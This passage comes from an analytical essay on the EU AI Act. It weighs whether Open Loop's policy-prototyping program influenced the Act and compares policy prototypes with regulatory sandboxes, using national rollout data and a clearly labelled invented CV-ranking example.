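Open Loop states on its page that "many of the key recommendations" from the program were included in the Act as adopted in 2024. It mentions clearer definitions, guidance on implementation, obligations tailored to risk, and sandboxes, but cites no specific amendment. Obligations tailored to risk and sandboxes were already in the 2021 draft that the companies were testing, so their presence in the final Act is not evidence that the program influenced it.

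The match on data quality is closer. Article 10 of the final Act requires data sets to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". But that phrase was already in the Parliament's version, which the organizers asked participants to discuss in 2022. Andrade and Zarra thus document that the idea came from the Parliament, and the companies can at most have helped keep it in the text during the negotiations. The companies had also asked for objective metrics to show when a data set is good enough, and Article 10 does not supply any.

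The other apparent success is a change of vocabulary. An organization that uses an AI system was a "user" in the draft and is a "deployer" in the final Act. Andrade and Zarra had noticed that some participants took "user" to mean the person affected by a decision, such as the patient in a hospital, and the new word removes that confusion. But the definition is almost the same as before, whereas the report had recommended that lawmakers revise or expand the list of actors and describe how they interact, for example by stating when a provider and a user who build a system together become "co-providers".

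The Act has no such category. It does require providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical access they need, which addresses part of the complaint about pre-trained models. But in August 2022, before the report came out, the Parliament's legal affairs committee was already working on how responsibility shifts between actors.

The report may still have influenced the Act. It appeared about a year before negotiators settled the text, and Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament leading its work on the Act, gave the keynote at the program's opening event. To prove influence, Open Loop would need an amendment that cites the report, a negotiator's account, or wording that first appeared in the report. Even then, influence would be a poor measure of the quality of the evidence, because lawmakers often ignore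 good findings and adopt poor ones.

### Having companies do the work

Many of these problems arose because the companies answered questions about the duties instead of carrying them out. In the 2020 program, companies had at least completed a short assessment. In this test, the organizers could have asked each company to write two pages of technical documentation and then given the pages to an official from the Maltese authority. That would have tested whether companies can produce the documents and whether a regulator can use them. The report raises the concern that documentation will become a "paper tiger" if regulators lack qualified staff, but companies are poorly placed to judge this.

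Human oversight needs this kind of test even more. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of methods, from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether its overseer has had training. An experiment would test whether that person's oversight works, and a company that passed the checklist could still fail it. Open Loop asked developers how much technical skill overseers need, which is further from the Act's goal than either method.

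The Knowledge Centre Data & Society, a Belgian research center, has studied the Act's human-oversight requirements. According to the website SAIG's summary of this work, Article 14 is hard to put into practice because it is flexible, and organizations that use AI need examples and criteria to judge whether their oversight is adequate. Open Loop's participants also wanted guidance, but most of them were companies that build AI systems.

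If participants draft the documents that a rule requires, outsiders can judge the drafts. For example, a company could write instructions for overseeing a hiring tool, and a recruiter could use them to try to catch a bad recommendation. Two equally confident companies might write instructions of very different quality, and asking them how confident they are would not reveal the difference. Drafting takes longer than answering questions, so a program with the same budget would probably include fewer companies, but this is usually worthwhile when the aim is to find faults in a text.

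Researchers can also follow what companies do afterward. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports three compliance actions carried out within eight weeks of a workshop. Logging fitted the developers' own priorities, and telling people that they were dealing with an AI documented something already in place. Technical documentation was an additional burden. Open Loop's participants had predicted that burden four years earlier. But lawmakers also need to know which duties companies would welcome and which they would put off, and people's behavior is a better guide to that than their predictions.

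Full compliance will take longer to observe. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product rules. Open Loop could then return to its 2022 participants and compare their answers with what they managed to do.

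## Choosing between a policy prototype and a regulatory sandbox

The AI Act requires every EU country to run or join at least one regulatory sandbox, which is another way to find out how the Act's duties work in practice. Like an Open Loop program, a sandbox puts companies through a trial and ends in a report, but it mainly reveals faults in products rather than in rules.

| | Policy prototype | Regulatory sandbox |
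|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | A draft or existing rule | A product, usually a new one |
| Convener | Anyone who can recruit companies; Meta and its partners in Open Loop's case | A regulator |
| Point in the life of the law | Ideally before adoption or revision | Usually once the law applies, or shortly before |
| Legal effect | None | Advice, protection from fines or a temporary waiver, depending on the sandbox |
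| People exposed to risk | Almost nobody, because companies only simulate compliance | Customers and others the product affects, if the test is live |
| Evidence | How several companies interpret and carry out the same text | How one product behaves and how the law applies to it |
| Who can act on it | Whoever can amend the text | The company and its regulator at once, lawmakers later |

These are the typical cases, but a regulator can also convene a policy prototype itself and would then hear first-hand about problems in its own text.

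### Why relief from rules is not the difference

Many definitions of a sandbox start with relief from legal requirements. In the OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* (2023), for example, participating firms "obtain a waiver from specific legal provisions", as they did in many of the financial sandboxes that made the idea popular. *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (Genicot and Moraes, 2025) describes an early case in the Philippines, where the central bank let two telecommunications companies pilot mobile money under relaxed rules in 2004 and issued guidelines on electronic money five years later.

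Many data protection sandboxes do not waive any legal requirements. France, Norway and Denmark have set them up to help companies develop products that process personal data, often with AI. EU data protection law does not let the authorities exempt anyone, so companies join for the advice. The French authority avoids the word "regulatory" and calls its program a "sandbox". Ranchordas (2021), in *Experimental lawmaking in the EU*, uses a definition that covers both sandboxes that temporarily waive or modify requirements for a limited number of participants and sandboxes that give them bespoke guidance.

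Neither the French program nor Open Loop's programs give companies relief from regulation. They differ because the French authority both advises a company about a particular product and enforces the relevant law, so the company can plan around its answer. In most Open Loop programs, companies can discuss what a duty means, but no participant has the authority to decide.

### What an AI Act sandbox offers

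A company that joins an AI Act sandbox agrees on a sandbox plan with the national authority, setting out the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods of the test. The authority then advises on risks and on how to meet the Act's requirements. It can suspend or end the test if the company cannot reduce a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Afterward, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results. The company can use the report to help show that its system complies, and the bodies that check compliance must count it in the company's favor, but it is not a certificate.

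The authority may not fine a participant that keeps to the plan and follows its guidance in good faith. The participant must still compensate anyone it harms, under ordinary liability rules. Negotiators added the protection from fines to the Commission's draft, but Genicot and Moraes doubt that it helps much under the AI Act itself. Most of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a system on the market or into service, and a sandbox test usually comes earlier.

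The protection could matter more under other laws, such as data protection law, which applies as soon as a company trains a system on personal data. The Act extends the protection to these laws if the authority responsible for them helped supervise the test and advised on compliance. Genicot and Moraes question whether the AI Act can restrict other regulators' powers in this way. The clearest relief is that companies in a sandbox may reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, under strict conditions, for certain systems that serve a substantial public interest such as public health. Still, Genicot and Moraes conclude that the main benefit is the dialogue with regulators, which the French sandbox also offers.

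Few companies can have that dialogue yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS) updated in October 2026. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were setting one up and 16 had not announced any plans. There was still only one in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). No later count seems to exist. A few more may have opened since, but most countries probably still have none, given the extra year to prepare.

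Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025. Ahern (2025) warns that if each country designs its sandbox differently, the Act may be interpreted differently from one country to another. The EU has started to address this. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Omnibus allows the Commission's AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox with priority for smaller companies. In early December 2026, the member states also agreed on a non-binding recommendation setting out common principles for sandboxes in general, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for these principles as a quiet attempt to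 simplify regulation from the bottom up.

### An invented example

Suppose a company with 20 employees sells a tool that ranks CVs, and lawmakers want such companies to document "how the system performs for relevant groups of applicants". The company, the duty and the results below are invented.

In a policy prototype, the duty is still a draft. The company spends four weeks trying to write the document for its own tool and soon gets stuck. It has no data on applicants' ethnicity, and it can't tell whether people returning from parental leave are a "relevant group". The tool also relies on another company's language model, and that company won't disclose its test results. The regulator reads this draft alongside drafts from eleven other companies. Some companies took "performs" to mean accuracy, and others took it to mean the share of each group that the tool recommends, so an employer couldn't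 compare two tools. The regulator rewrites the duty to specify the groups, the measure and what to do when data are missing. The company now has a realistic idea of what the duty will cost. The exercise doesn't affect any real applicants, but it also doesn't establish whether the tool is fair.

In a sandbox, the duty is already law. The company and the regulator agree on a six-month test with two employers, whose recruiters read every CV themselves and then compare their choices with the tool's ranking. The comparison shows that the tool penalizes gaps in employment, which lowers the ranking of many women. The company changes the tool and repeats the test. If it could not fix the problem, the regulator could stop the trial. The regulator also learns that the company's documentation met the legal requirements but did not identify the problem, because nobody had treated people with career breaks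 as a group. It can publish guidance on this, but it can't amend the law, and it has examined one tool instead of twelve.

The sandbox also exposes applicants to some risk, though this is fairly small as long as recruiters read every CV. A more realistic test would let the tool decide which CVs a recruiter sees, and a fault could then keep someone from getting a job. Under the AI Act, a company that tests a high-risk system on people in real conditions generally needs their informed consent, which job applicants may feel unable to refuse.

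### Where Open Loop places the two methods

In their work with Demos Helsinki, Andrade and colleagues sort experimental governance into three families, according to the stage of policymaking at which the experiment takes place:

- **Experimental lawmaking** builds the experiment into the law and belongs mainly to implementation. It includes sunset clauses and regulatory sandboxes.
- **Experimental policymaking** uses methods such as randomized trials to inform decisions and evaluate their results.
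- **Experimental design** helps to formulate a policy in the first place. It includes policy prototyping and challenge prizes, which reward the best solution to a public problem.

Andrade and colleagues' second report, from April 2023, sets three aims for governing new technology. Governance should be anticipatory, looking for opportunities and risks before a technology has spread. It should be inclusive, so that the people a technology affects can influence decisions about it. And it should be holistic, connecting the development of technology and policy from the first idea to the final evaluation. The report illustrates each aim with two cases of one approach: sandboxes for anticipation, testbeds for inclusion and policy prototyping for holism. Andrade and colleagues caution that they chose these pairings partly for convenience and that each approach can serve several aims.

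A testbed is a real or simulated setting in which several partners try out a technology. Melbourne's testbed, set up in 2018, involved 26 industry partners in tests of technologies such as 5G and urban sensors. The other testbed case is Rwanda, where the aviation authority developed new drone rules with the health ministry and other partners after a startup began delivering blood by drone. Andrade and colleagues acknowledge that the Rwandan case was not strictly a testbed, and they leave open whether Melbourne's approach can also lead to new rules.

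Andrade and colleagues mainly criticize sandboxes for assessing technology while taking policy "for granted". Malta's Technology Assurance Sandbox supports this criticism. Startups join for two years, an auditor repeatedly checks their technology against set standards, and those that pass receive a certificate, but the process does not evaluate the standards themselves. The other sandbox case, in Colombia, partly contradicts the claim. The country's data protection authority helps companies design AI projects that protect privacy, and it also mentions using the experience to suggest changes to Colombian regulations. However, Andrade and colleagues report only this intention, not any resulting rule change. The Philippine case is stronger evidence against the claim, because the regulator had no rules for mobile money when the pilots began and wrote them afterward.

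Timing is a more practical limit, as Spain's sandbox shows. Andrade and colleagues describe the pilot, which Spain launched with the Commission in June 2022, as an attempt to improve the AI Act while it was still a draft. But the sandbox admitted its first systems only in 2025, after the Act had become law, so the participants' experience could improve the guidelines but not the original text. Open Loop also began testing the draft in June 2022 and published its results that November. Sandboxes can examine the law, but they tend to do so slowly and cover only the provisions that affect a participating product.

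Neither of the examples used to present prototyping as the holistic method resembles an Open Loop program, so the case is weaker than it looks. The first is the software precertification pilot that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran from 2017 to 2022. The agency wanted to judge the developers of medical software as well as their individual products, so that trustworthy developers could face a lighter process. It tested the idea on past applications and on new ones that companies volunteered. It concluded that it needed new legal powers to adopt the approach, and it recommended legislation. Outsiders running a test would have been less likely to find this, because their test would not have depended on the agency's powers.

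The second example is Singapore's health ministry, which has supported robots and other autonomous systems in long-term care since 2014. The program mostly tested technology in people's homes, including monitoring systems in the public housing of older people who lived alone, but it also produced a framework for integrating robots into health care. Andrade and colleagues fairly call the two cases "closely related" to policy prototyping, but both were government pilots backed by public money and authority. An Open Loop program can help with formulating policy, the stage where the first report placed prototyping, but it ends before anybody enforces or evaluates the rule.

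### What companies want from sandboxes and what sandboxes deliver

Open Loop also asked companies about sandboxes in its 2022 test of the AI Act, which included a "bonus activity" on the draft's sandbox article for interested participants. Andrade and Zarra report that the companies thought sandboxes could encourage innovation and strengthen compliance, but only with preconditions such as legal certainty and a collaborative environment, which the draft hardly covered. The report recommends that the EU provide these, along with transparency, guidance and protection from enforcement. A separate report in April 2023 examined the sandbox's goals and the conditions for meeting them. Open Loop summarizes that report's advice as clear goals, technical expertise and transparency.

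This is reasonable evidence of what would attract companies, which matters because participation is voluntary. But the 2022 participants were reacting to a draft article, and those who chose the activity were probably keener on sandboxes than most. Their wishes also reflect their position as companies, whereas someone whose job application goes through an experimental tool might care more about the right to refuse or to claim compensation.

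Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) reviews the decade after Britain's financial regulator announced the first well-known sandbox. Allen, an American law professor and longtime critic of the model, found little evidence that sandboxes benefit anyone but the participating firms. The best study, by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, found that the British sandbox helped young financial technology companies raise capital and innovate. But investors may just have treated admission as an endorsement, and the economists say their results do not prove a benefit to society overall.

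Sandboxes also take a lot of resources to run. A 2019 report from a United Nations office and a Cambridge research center found that almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. It also found that regulators didn't need a live test to resolve most of the questions that came up. Cross-border sandboxes have also been difficult to run. When an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once, 38 applied and two reached live testing.

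Allen's concern about rolling back consumer protection applies less to the AI Act's sandboxes, which mostly offer advice and leave companies liable for harm. The doubts about what regulators learn apply more readily to them. Neither companies that already comply nor companies that deny the law applies to them have much reason to join a sandbox, so regulators see an unrepresentative group. A regulator may also become a "cheerleader" for the companies it has chosen to help. Policy prototyping avoids this problem because nobody has to make a particular product succeed. But its participants are also volunteers, and a sponsor such as Meta may care a great deal about the rule being tested. There is even less evidence that policy prototyping benefits the public, since nobody seems to have done a comparable study of it.

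### When to use each method, and how to combine them

A policy prototype is the better choice while a policy's text can still change and it is unclear what the text means or whether different kinds of companies can carry it out. A prototype is cheap enough to repeat with a new draft. It also suits testing duties for dangerous systems, since companies can work through the paperwork without exposing anyone to the product. Whoever can amend the text should take part or at least commit to responding to the results.

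A sandbox makes more sense when the law is settled but a new product is hard to fit into it, or when the aim is to learn how the product behaves with real users. The regulator needs enough technical staff to challenge what the company tells it, and the authority to stop the test. If a company only needs to know how the regulator interprets a definition, an advice office can answer that for much less money.

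Sandboxes can also reveal problems that a prototype could help solve. If several exit reports describe trouble with the same duty, a lawmaker can draft an amendment and test it with a wider group of companies, including some that would never join a sandbox. The lawmaker would need to see the reports, though, and Genicot and Moraes point out that authorities need a participant's agreement to publish its exit report. The Act requires annual reports with lessons from the sandboxes and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the law, but authorities may publish abstracts instead of the full reports. *Designing Effective Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), by the data policy think tank CIPL, recommends publishing exit reports or summaries and using them to refine guidance and policy.

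Companies can also skip the sandbox and test a high-risk system in real conditions for six months, renewable once. Genicot and Moraes think this may be faster, but it comes with less guidance and no exit report, so lawmakers would learn little from it. Constant learning is also a drawback for companies that want settled rules. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation" and argues that this makes the Act less stable. Revising the guidance at fixed intervals, rather than after every sandbox, would reduce this instability.

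Prototypes can help sandboxes in turn. Spain's guidelines came from 12 systems whose providers had the regulator's help. Companies that had no such help could now try to follow the guidelines on their own and show the authority where they get stuck. Testing the AI Act's technical standards this way is more urgent. According to EPRS, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in development. National sandboxes are due four months before the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027, which leaves them little time to influence the standards, but companies could start testing the drafts now.
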